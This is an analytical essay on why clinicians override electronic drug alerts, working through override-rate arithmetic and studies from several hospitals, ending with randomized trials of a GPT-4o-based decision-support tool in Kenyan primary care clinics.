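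Suppose two hospitals each show 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are relevant (*p* = 5%). Attentive clinicians at the first heed 90% of relevant alerts and 5% of irrelevant ones. Clinicians at the second do not distinguish between relevant and irrelevant alerts and heed 9.25% of both.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Attentive clinicians | Indiscriminate clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts heeded | 45 | about 5 |
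| Relevant alerts missed | 5 | about 45 |
| Irrelevant alerts heeded | about 48 | about 88 |
| Override rate | 90.75% | 90.75% |
| Overrides of irrelevant alerts, as a share of all overrides | 99.4% | 95.0% |

Both groups have the same override rate, but the second, indiscriminate group misses nine times as many relevant alerts. Chart review would not clearly expose the problem either, because reviewers who approve every override of an irrelevant alert will approve 95% of that group's overrides.

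A better clinician can have a higher override rate. If the attentive group stopped changing orders in response to irrelevant alerts, its override rate would rise from 90.75% to 95.5%. Clinicians who judged every alert correctly would override 95%. To meet a target of, say, 80%, these hospitals would therefore have to improve the alerts or have clinicians change many prescriptions for no good reason.

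The formula also undermines Wachter's suggestion to remove any alert that people always click out of. A 100% override rate could mean that none of the alerts were relevant, or that some were and nobody heeded them, as with the UCSF overdose alert, which had a 100% override rate for that order.

An override rate can set an upper limit on how attentive clinicians were. The relevant alerts they heeded cannot outnumber all the alerts they heeded, so *h* can be no higher than the share of all alerts heeded divided by *p*. If 5% of alerts are relevant, an override rate of 90.75% does not limit *h*, because clinicians heeded enough alerts to have heeded every relevant one. At a rate of 99%, they heeded only 10 of every 1,000 alerts, and so at most 10 of the 50 relevant ones. If clinicians were paying attention, the closer the rate is to 100%, the fewer relevant alerts there must have been.

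With more than one measurement, an analyst can solve for the rest. The 2006 review includes a study by Oppenheim and colleagues of dose alerts for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all these alerts and 48% of those that were correct for the patient, so they heeded 32% of all alerts and 52% of the correct ones. The review gives 36.5% and 39% as the shares of false alerts in this study and one other, but doesn't make clear which figure belongs to which study. With either figure, the correct alerts that doctors heeded make up about 32% or 33% of all alerts, which is practically all the alerts they heeded. Unlike either group in the table, these doctors almost never changed an order because of a false alert but let about half of the correct ones pass.

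An alert can also be correct without being relevant. In the other study in the review to examine this, by Weingart and colleagues (2003), reviewers looked at cases in which primary care doctors overrode a valid alert and agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of them. Some of the correct kidney alerts may likewise have concerned doses that the doctor had good reason to keep.

Estimating *p* requires a chart review of both heeded and overridden alerts, like the Seoul review that found 7.3% of selected alerts relevant. Measuring *h* is harder because relevant alerts are rare. A planted test, which inserts a case known to be dangerous into normal work, measures *h* directly, but the hospital must ensure that the order never reaches a patient. Van der Sijs used a safer version in a laboratory, where residents handled alerts for prepared patient cases without knowing the study's real purpose.

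### Comparing alerts that differ in risk

Without such a test, an analyst can compare override rates between groups of alerts that ought to differ in relevance. Suppose 20% of severe alerts are relevant and 5% of the others are. The attentive clinicians in the example would override 78% of the severe alerts and 90.75% of the others, while the indiscriminate ones would override 90.75% of both. A difference is therefore some evidence that clinicians distinguish between alerts. If there is no difference, either clinicians do not distinguish between them or the severity label is only weakly related to relevance.

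The older studies in the 2006 review differ on whether doctors override high-level alerts less often than low-level ones. In a teaching hospital that Nightingale and colleagues studied, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones. They also overrode 85% of high-level interaction alerts and 93% of low-level ones. In the primary care study by Weingart and colleagues, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 85% of low-level ones.

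The gap in the teaching hospital is also less convincing than it looks. According to the review, that hospital's software was one of several systems that required a password or a reason to override the most dangerous alerts. Some doctors may have changed the order because overriding took more effort, whether or not they had read the warning more carefully. Comparing override rates across severity levels is fair only if every alert takes the same steps to override.

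Yoo and colleagues found that doctors in the Seoul emergency department overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Adjusting for other factors narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. Doctors may have read alerts more carefully when patients were sicker. But orders for very sick patients also change more often for other reasons, and this log counts some alerts as heeded when the doctor re-entered the order.

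### Allergy alerts in Alabama

A recent example from Alabama is harder to interpret. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed every allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's 1,306-bed hospital. There were 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

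If the prescribers were weighing each alert, several features of the alerts should have made a difference. An alert is more likely to matter if the recorded reaction could be life-threatening, if the ordered drug is exactly the one on the allergy list, or if the patient has no record of having received it before. The published counts allow all three comparisons:

| Alerts | Heeded | Override rate |
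|---|---|---|
| Potentially life-threatening reaction | about 120 of 8,100 | 98.5% |
| Other recorded reaction | about 600 of 54,900 | 98.9% |
| Exact match with the recorded allergy | 120 of 9,806 | 98.8% |
| Related drug only | 954 of 91,686 | 99.0% |
| No record of earlier use | 356 of 30,135 | 98.8% |
| Patient had received the drug before | 718 of 71,357 | 99.0% |

The comparison by severity covers only the roughly 63,000 alerts with a recorded reaction. Masud and colleagues also divide the alerts for related drugs into "probable" and "possible" matches, but they define these terms in opposite ways in different parts of the paper, so it is safer to combine the two groups.

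The differences are all in the expected direction, and several are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but none is big enough to matter in practice. Doctors heeded about 15 of every 1,000 alerts about life-threatening reactions, compared with 11 of every 1,000 about milder ones.

One explanation is that the prescribers clicked through automatically. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect an allergy alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The most common recorded reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which is an odd answer to an allergy alert. The limit from the formula also supports this explanation. If only 5% of the exact-match alerts were relevant, or about 490, prescribers would have heeded at most 120 of those and missed at least three-quarters.

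The other explanation is that nearly all the alerts were false alarms. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. More than half of the alerts were for opioids, and the reactions behind the overridden alerts were most often itching, rash and nausea. The "life-threatening" group is also less serious than its name suggests, because more than half of its overridden alerts listed "swelling", which can mean a dangerous reaction in the throat or a swollen ankle.

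But the researchers did not check whether patients had tolerated the earlier doses, and they note that a drug such as vancomycin can cause a reaction in someone who took it before without trouble. Earlier use also cannot explain the other 30% of alerts. If doctors had been relying on past tolerance, they should have overridden noticeably fewer alerts for patients with no record of having taken the drug, but the override rates were almost identical. However, some of the patients with no record may have received the drug at another hospital.

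Masud and colleagues see the hospital's overall override rate of 81.3% for interruptive alerts as consistent with automatic clicking. I think it is better evidence that clinicians there don't dismiss every window alike, because if they did, the override rate for allergy alerts would also be near 81%. It seems more likely that prescribers reasonably concluded from experience that allergy alerts are almost always wrong, and then stopped looking at individual ones.

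Comparing the features one at a time hides the most informative cases. The hospital could instead select alerts where the recorded reaction was anaphylaxis, the drug was an exact match and the patient had no record of receiving it since the reaction. If prescribers override 99% of these alerts, they are very probably not reading them. A pharmacist could review the whole group in a reasonable time.

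Comparing override rates by severity label can also miss ways in which clinicians distinguish between alerts. The American outpatient doctors in the study by Isaac and colleagues hardly responded to the labels, but their override rates differed widely between drug classes, so they were evidently responding to something the labels did not capture. An analyst should therefore break the rate down by drug pair or by rule before concluding that clinicians treat all alerts alike.

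Some poor alerts can be identified from their rules alone, without judging whether clinicians were paying attention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help hospital nurses arrange assessments for suicidal patients. It was based on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, not on the reason for the current admission. Another alert, meant for staff admitting a patient, fired when an outpatient clinician merely opened the record. Checking such rules against a few charts takes less work than studying the people who dismiss the alerts, so it is a sensible place to start.

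### Response over time

If clinicians grow tired of alerts or form a habit of dismissing them, override rates should rise with exposure. Rates have risen at several hospitals. According to the 2006 review, Abookire and colleagues found that the override rate for definite-allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital rose from 49% to 73% over five years. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a smaller increase at two academic centres, from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

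The override rate can rise without the same people becoming less attentive, because over several years staff leave, allergy lists grow, vendors add rules, and more of the patients are already taking the drug that triggers the alert. Comparisons between hospitals are also inconclusive. Van der Sijs and her colleagues saw no relationship between the number of alerts per order and the override rate, but they had only a handful of studies to compare. Alerts appeared on 36% of orders in one hospital and 30% in another practice, but doctors overrode 90% of alerts in the hospital and 55% in the practice.

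Following individual doctors is more informative. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covered all the doctors in a large hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among those who received more alerts. They also rose more among trainees and fellows than among senior faculty, and less among surgeons than among doctors in other specialties. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would the busiest doctors renewing more and more prescriptions for drugs their patients already tolerated, so the analysis would need to separate new drugs from renewals.

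Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, avoided some of these problems by studying a single new alert from its first day. A hospital campus in Singapore introduced the alert in March 2017 because urinary catheters can cause infections. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for a long time. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, in which case it would return the next time someone opened the record. By December 2018 it had appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time.

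The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, *H*, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new *H* = old *H* + α × (*a* − old *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, the score is 0.10 after one dismissal, 0.65 after ten in a row and 0.88 after twenty. If the doctor then responds properly once, it falls to 0.79. The score is in effect an average of the doctor's past responses, weighted toward recent ones.

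Doctors were more likely to dismiss the next alert when their scores were higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in *H* was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal, depending on α. Because the analysis compared each doctor with themselves at other times, the result can't be explained by some doctors always dismissing alerts. The association held from first-year interns to attending physicians.

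This fits the habit theory, but the design of the alert could produce much of the same pattern. A doctor who dismissed the alert would see it again for the same patient, and their reason for dismissing it, such as an obvious need for the catheter or another team's responsibility for it, might still apply. A doctor who answered the alert would next see it for a different patient. Past dismissals would then predict future ones even if the doctor considered each alert afresh. Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many alerts each doctor had received about each patient, which partly addresses this problem, and they do not claim to have shown causation. A stricter test would use only the first alert each doctor sees for each new patient.

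The design also inflated the dismissal rate, because answering an alert stopped it while dismissing it led to more alerts. One neglected catheter could therefore add dozens of dismissals to the total. Each patient triggered more than 30 alerts on average.

Overload is also hard to separate from repetition. Overload should make doctors respond worse on busy days than on quiet ones. A doctor desensitized to one alert by repetition should ignore it on quiet days too, but still read an unfamiliar one. An analyst can test this by counting, each time an alert appears, how many others the doctor received that day and how often the doctor had seen this one before. Wang and colleagues had the second count but knew little about the first, because they lacked data on other types of alert. Their results are therefore more informative about repetition than about overload.

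### How long the alert stays open

Response times seem to measure attention directly, because a doctor who closes an alert in half a second has not read it. When doctors in Singapore dismissed an alert, they did so in under one second 14.5% of the time and in under three seconds 79.5% of the time. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

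These times look worse than they are. The alert's main message was a sentence of about 18 words on catheters and infections, which takes most people around five seconds to read. The average doctor apparently had time to read it when it first appeared, and had no reason to read it again because the text was the same for every patient. By the sixtieth alert, the doctor needed only to recognise it and consider the patient. One second is usually too short even for that, but three seconds may be enough.

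Drug interaction alerts are different because the drugs they name vary from alert to alert. A doctor who closes one in under a second cannot know which drugs it named, unless they had expected the warning when placing the order. Some of the doctors who spoke to Newton and colleagues did expect alerts. One described reading an alert properly the first time, deciding it was not relevant, and by the next day remembering only that conclusion, not the drugs. Because of poor alerts, this doctor had developed a habit that would also lead them to dismiss a good one. Others said that some alerts they overrode quickly were still useful because they prompted a moment's thought.

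Response times are most useful when compared across alerts. If a clinician spends two seconds on a familiar warning and ten on an unfamiliar one, they are probably reading selectively. If they spend one second on each, they are probably reading neither. The comparison works best within one clinician, since people read and click at different speeds. It also needs an upper limit on response times, because when an alert stays open for two minutes, the doctor may have gone to answer the phone.

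Surveying clinicians is a useful check on the log. In a survey of British general practitioners that the 2006 review cites, 22% admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. People tend to understate such habits, so the true share may have been higher.

### Whether the alert reaches the person who decides

Sometimes a clinician reads an alert carefully but cannot act on it. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, followed 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams on their rounds and interviewed 16 prescribers. Senior doctors strongly influenced prescribing decisions but rarely used the computer. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press report on the study, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the junior doctors who used the system received the alerts, and that teams generally ignored the information.

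A consultant might tell a junior doctor to prescribe co-trimoxazole for a woman on warfarin, then move on to the next bed. The junior doctor sees an alert while typing the order. To heed it, they would have to call the consultant back and question the decision in front of the team, so they may override the alert even after reading it in full.

In the formula, this lowers *h* just as inattention would, because the alert is relevant but the order still goes ahead. But rewriting the alert or training the junior doctor to read more carefully would achieve little, because the information needs to reach the consultant or arrive before the round.

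Wang and colleagues cite later research by Baysari's group in which junior doctors read 78% of alerts and senior doctors read 17%. Together with the ward-round study, this suggests that alerts there went mostly to people who would read them but could not easily act on them, and that the people who could act seldom read the alerts they received. Wang and colleagues also cite two other studies in which seniority made no difference to how often doctors overrode alerts. These findings are compatible because a junior doctor who reads an alert and defers to a senior colleague looks the same in the log as a senior doctor who ignores it.

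A hospital can examine this by comparing orders that doctors enter on ward rounds with those they enter alone, for the same alerts and similar patients. If the override rate is much higher on rounds, the way the team works is a likely cause. In Singapore, 46% of the catheter alerts appeared during ward rounds, so a large share of a hospital's alerts may appear then. This does not seem to have been the problem at UCSF, because the alert reached both the doctor who wrote the order and a pharmacist whose job was to check it.

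### Is it rational to ignore most alerts?

Inattention is easier to defend when most alerts are false. *Alert Fatigue*, a short guide, states that the vast majority of order entry alerts are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. If so, a doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them will usually be right, and will have more time for patients.

The strength of this argument depends on how long it takes to find a relevant alert. Suppose that reading an alert and checking the chart takes 20 seconds. If 5% of alerts are relevant, the doctor will find one about every 7 minutes, which sounds worthwhile. If 0.5% are relevant, finding one takes more than an hour, and the doctor could probably do more good by spending that hour with a patient.

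Not every relevant alert prevents an injury, so an even better measure is the harm that reading alerts would avoid. According to the 2006 review, preventable adverse drug events followed 0.8% of the overrides in the primary care study by Weingart and colleagues. That is one for every 125 overrides, which would take about 42 minutes to read at 20 seconds each. Preventing an injury would be a good use of that time, although it would take longer in practice because reading an alert does not guarantee a better decision. In a hospital study of allergy alerts by Hsieh and colleagues, however, none of the adverse events after overrides were preventable, so ignoring the alerts may have been harmless there.

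So it can be rational to ignore one kind of alert and irrational to ignore another in the same hospital. We would therefore expect doctors who ignore alerts for good reason to give more attention to the kinds that have been right in the past. The kidney alerts in the study by Oppenheim and colleagues show a pattern like this, and the Alabama allergy alerts do not.

The doctor's incentives also differ from the patient's. Reading an alert always takes the doctor 20 seconds, while the patient bears almost all of the harm if the doctor dismisses a correct one. Dismissing every alert can therefore feel sensible to each doctor on any given day and still be bad for the hospital.

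The usual reply is that the rare true alert gets lost among the others. Wachter goes further and calls an unnecessary alert dangerous in itself, because it makes people less likely to notice the next necessary one. If he is right, *p* and *h* are linked, and clinicians at a hospital that adds irrelevant alerts will gradually become less attentive to the relevant ones. The distinction between poor alerts and inattentive clinicians would then be partly one of timing, since the poor alerts would come first and the inattention would follow. The rise in overrides among doctors who received the most alerts is consistent with Wachter's claim, but trials that reduce the number of alerts are a better test.

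The harm from a missed alert also depends on who else is checking. If their mistakes are independent, two attentive clinicians who each miss 10% of relevant alerts will both miss the same one 1% of the time, while two indiscriminate clinicians who each heed 9.25% will both miss it 82% of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a pharmacist who trusts the doctor may read the alert less carefully, and the doctor may count on the pharmacist to catch an error. At UCSF the nurse came after the doctor and the pharmacist, so she had more reason than either to think that someone had already checked the dose.

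## Changing the alerts and measuring the effect

A hospital cannot tell from an override rate alone whether its alerts are poor or its clinicians are inattentive, but it can change the alerts and see how clinicians respond. If needless warnings were wearing clinicians out, removing them should make clinicians respond better to the rest. If clinicians were closing alerts unread, requiring an extra step before an override should make many of them reconsider, while those with a good reason will still override.

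If a hospital only compares results before and after it changes its alerts, it can't separate the effect of the change from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as the arrival of new junior doctors. Removing alerts also changes which alerts count toward the override rate, so the rate can change even if clinicians behave the same way.

### Choosing alerts to switch off

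Hospitals can start by asking clinicians which alerts they could do without. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, tried this in a Dutch hospital where doctors had overridden 1,963 interaction alerts in a month. Of the 86 different warnings overridden, 24 accounted for 72% of the overrides. The researchers showed these 24 to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could safely switch each one off everywhere.

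Most of the 24 respondents wanted fewer interaction alerts, but they disagreed about which ones to remove. Only 13 voted to remove even the warning chosen most often. Opinions differed between specialties and within them, partly because departments monitored patients differently. For example, a warning about high potassium may be unnecessary on a ward that measures potassium every morning but useful on one that does not.

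The respondents were more willing to remove the alerts that doctors overrode most often, perhaps because these were the worst alerts or perhaps because they were the most tiresome. Respondents often argued that an alert could be removed because doctors already knew about the interaction, but that is a weak reason to switch it off for a whole hospital. New doctors may not know about the interaction, and experienced doctors may not realise that a patient is taking both drugs. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggest testing alternatives, such as different alerts for different specialties, or passive alerts while a patient's blood results stay within limits.

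Hospitals may also be slow to remove alerts even when clinicians complain. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians and people who approve or maintain alerts. The committees were reluctant to add new interruptive alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones. Some members said some colleagues feared that someone would miss a problem if an alert didn't interrupt them. One information systems employee considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. An alert could meet that standard even if clinicians accepted it for the wrong patients.

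### Fewer alerts in Baltimore and Gunma

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off alerts for drug interactions that its software vendor graded "intermediate" and kept the alerts for "severe" ones. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

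One window could contain several alerts, and a doctor had to accept or override them all together. The researchers therefore looked separately at orders that had triggered only one alert:

| Orders with a single alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts shown | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts heeded | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate alerts heeded | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts heeded | 21.4% | 17.9% |

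The override rate for interaction alerts improved slightly, from 97.9% to 96.1%, but the number of orders clinicians cancelled after such an alert fell by more than half. Nobody reviewed the charts to see whether the cancellations that no longer happened would have protected patients, and the hospital could not tell how often clinicians had re-entered a cancelled order.

The rate may have improved without any change in clinicians' behaviour. Suppose there were also 4,461 severe alerts before the change, and clinicians heeded 175 of them. The other 223 heeded alerts would then have come from 14,756 intermediate ones, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% even if clinicians treated severe alerts as they had before. Knight and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, because their data from before the change did not distinguish the two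 grades.

The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of attention because the hospital did not change them. If clinicians had been overloaded, they should have heeded a larger share of these alerts once there were fewer interaction warnings. They heeded the same share of duplicate alerts as before, and the sample was large enough to make a change of more than half a percentage point unlikely. They heeded a smaller share of allergy alerts than before.

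This result is evidence against the idea that removing any large group of alerts is enough to restore attention, but it does not rule out alert fatigue. Almost one order in six still triggered an alert, and duplicate warnings had not become rarer, so clinicians desensitized to them would have had no reason to recover. All these alerts also appeared in the same window, with the same font, colour and override button, so if overriding was a habit, the cue for it was still there.

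More recently, Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two alerts that had little bearing on safety. One notified doctors that they were prescribing a "powerful drug" and required no action. The other warned that the hospital would receive a lower payment for a prescription with seven or more drugs. Together, they had appeared about 13,000 times a month, which would take roughly 18 hours of doctors' time at five seconds per alert.

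Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* that removing the alerts did not significantly change prescribing, but two of their results were statistically significant. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, and the share containing powerful drugs began to fall by about a tenth of a percentage point a month relative to its earlier trend.

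The rise would make sense if the payment alert had been discouraging a few long prescriptions. The fall is harder to attribute to the removal, because removing a notice about powerful drugs should not make doctors prescribe fewer of them. Something else was probably changing at the hospital, and the study had no comparison hospital to show what. The analysis also dates the removal to January 2022, a month before the survey that reportedly prompted it, so it may compare the wrong months.

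In that survey, 55% of the doctors said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. The researchers did not measure whether this became less common, or whether doctors responded better to the remaining alerts, so it is unclear from the study whether the hospital reduced alert fatigue. It did spare its doctors many interruptions, with what looks like a small downside.

### A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units

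A Dutch trial provides stronger evidence that a shorter list of alerts can improve care. Its protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which all units eventually switch to the new system in random order. Researchers can then compare units that have switched with units that have not, and compare each unit before and after its own switch.

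The new system warned only of interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019, and its main outcome was the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received. Patients received 26.2 of these per 1,000 drug administrations under the tailored system and 35.6 without it. The rate was 26% lower with the tailored system, or 12% lower after adjusting for differences between units and patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a later review, reports that staff also monitored more of the high-risk combinations appropriately and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

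This outcome avoids most of the counting problems of an override rate because it depends on whether a patient received the two drugs, regardless of how many alert windows opened or what the doctor clicked. But it still measures only prescribing, and some patients may have needed a high-risk combination.

The result is harder to interpret as evidence about attention because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In those five, a fall in high-risk combinations would suggest that doctors responded better after the other warnings were removed, provided the old software had also flagged the same combinations. In the other four, it would show only that a few good alerts are better than none. The 12% figure combines both groups, so it does not isolate the effect of removing alerts.

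The trial is consistent with the result from Baltimore. The Baltimore hospital kept the alerts its vendor graded severe, while the Dutch units kept alerts chosen for their own type of patient. A shorter list may improve attention only if clinicians find the remaining alerts worth reading.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can also keep its alerts and make the serious ones more prominent, an approach called tiering. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared tiered and untiered alerts for hospital inpatients. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, the data came from two hospitals in 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without.

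Better attention may not explain the whole difference. Clinicians almost never accept every alert of any kind by choice, but a hard stop with no override would produce exactly 100% acceptance. The old home-built system at Brigham and Women's Hospital handled its most serious interactions this way. If the tiered hospital did the same, its figure reflects what the software allowed. The two hospitals may also have differed in their patients and staff.

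Severity labels alone seem to have less effect. Isaac and colleagues found that American outpatient clinicians overrode high-severity interaction alerts almost as often as low-severity ones. A fairer test of tiering would isolate the effect of format by randomly assigning clinicians to see severe alerts in either a distinctive format or the ordinary one, with the same text and the same number of clicks to override.

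### Making overrides harder

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) note in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that earlier interaction alerts had achieved modest results because clinicians seldom responded to them. The same team also tested a much stronger measure for warfarin and co-trimoxazole, the combination in the example of the 74-year-old woman. This was a nearly hard stop that clinicians could get past only by taking extra steps.

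Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. Half worked with the nearly hard stop. According to Penn Medicine, the others kept the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a "desired response" when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

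The university's review board stopped the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed immediately. Two needed co-trimoxazole and two needed warfarin.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the hard stop produced about 85 more. That is one harmful delay for every 21 extra changed orders. Whether the hard stop was worthwhile depends on how much harm the original orders would have caused. If one in 20 would have led to a serious bleed, the hard stop prevented about four bleeds and caused four delays. The net effect would then depend on how severe the bleeds would have been, how much harm the delays did, and any harm from the alternative drugs.

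The trial's definition of success also hid delays in treatment. It counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who spent an hour getting approval for an urgent prescription would have counted as a success. Some of the delayed treatments may therefore be among the 111 successes. The override rate in the hard-stop group was about half that in the control group, but nobody could have told from that rate that patients were waiting for treatment.

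Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used a similar barrier for drug combinations that package inserts advise against. To override one of these alerts, a doctor had to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, which the software changed every day. Nasuhara and colleagues found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%) in the year ending in November 2012.

Every doctor had contacted a pharmacist, so simple inattention cannot explain those overrides. It might explain some of the initial orders, because doctors cancelled 59 of them after the alert. The cancelled orders included dangerous combinations of the antifungal voriconazole and the sedative triazolam. For statins with fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, doctors overrode the alert 35 times and cancelled 8 orders. Those who overrode it probably knew the warning and had decided that their patients needed both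 drugs.

The recorded reasons do not help confirm this, because nearly all were recorded as "others". A conversation with a pharmacist may have produced a good reason, but the software recorded only that the pharmacist had issued a password. The researchers found no incidents from the interactions in the records of patients who received the drug combinations. But with only 111 cases, a true rate of harm as high as about 2.7% could still have produced none.

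The total of 170 depends on two counting decisions. The log contained 1,449 alerts. Merging same-day repeats for the same patient, doctor and drugs left 531, and merging repeats across visits left 170. Some of the same-day repeats came from doctors who pressed "cancel" thinking it would cancel the alert, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. Other doctors cancelled the order on purpose, thought about it, and reordered the drugs.

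If a doctor cancelled an order and reordered it an hour later, the Hokkaido study counted this as an override, but the Philadelphia study counted it as a desired response. The two hospitals' rates of changed orders, 35% and 57%, therefore can't be used to fairly compare password requirements with nearly hard stops. The Hokkaido study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 59 orders an ordinary alert would have stopped.

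### Advice from a language model in Nairobi

A language model can read the clinician's notes as well as the coded data that ordinary alert rules use, so in principle it could withhold a warning that does not fit the case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied such a system at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there are seen by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship.

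Penda's tool, AI Consult, covers the whole visit, not just prescriptions. When a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with local guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is a passive alert that the clinician may open, and red is an interruptive alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician does not have to change anything in response.

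Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert started a new check, which could produce a second red alert about notes the clinician was still writing.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. For the rest, the model ran in the background and the software logged its advice without showing it to them. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

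Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last rating of at least one part of the visit was red. Unlike an override rate, this measure can account for clinicians who address a risk without changing the prescription. For example, if a doctor kept co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin but added an INR test, the model could check the new plan and withdraw the warning. The silent group also shows how many problems clinicians would have resolved without advice.

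At first, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the tool's advice. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so in March it began an active campaign in which colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool and managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

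The software had been slow, and some red alerts had not appeared reliably. Penda fixed these faults during the first month, so the improvement could have come from the repairs, the coaching or both. It is therefore not clear that the clinicians had been inattentive. Among the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, those rates rose again towards the end of the campaign.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions were mostly larger after the campaign began:

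| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6%, not significant | 16% |
| Treatment | 4%, not significant | 13% |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. The model missed many of the remaining errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment advice ended red, but also in 34% of those where it ended green. The colour was unrelated to the error rate for the choice of tests.

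Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and Penda was coaching them to satisfy a model that processed those notes. The physicians judged errors from the same notes, so a clinician who had always asked about a symptom but now wrote it down would appear to make fewer errors. History-taking, which improved most, is especially prone to this effect. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with a κ of 0.22 for treatment.

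Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which is roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error, although it also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in the study's result. OpenAI made the model, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several other authors worked for Penda, which had designed and promoted the tool. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the findings, but independent evidence would be more persuasive.

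The study found no significant difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the treatment they wanted.

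A larger test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Three of the Penda staff behind the earlier study co-wrote the paper, so the trial is not fully independent of the tool's developers.

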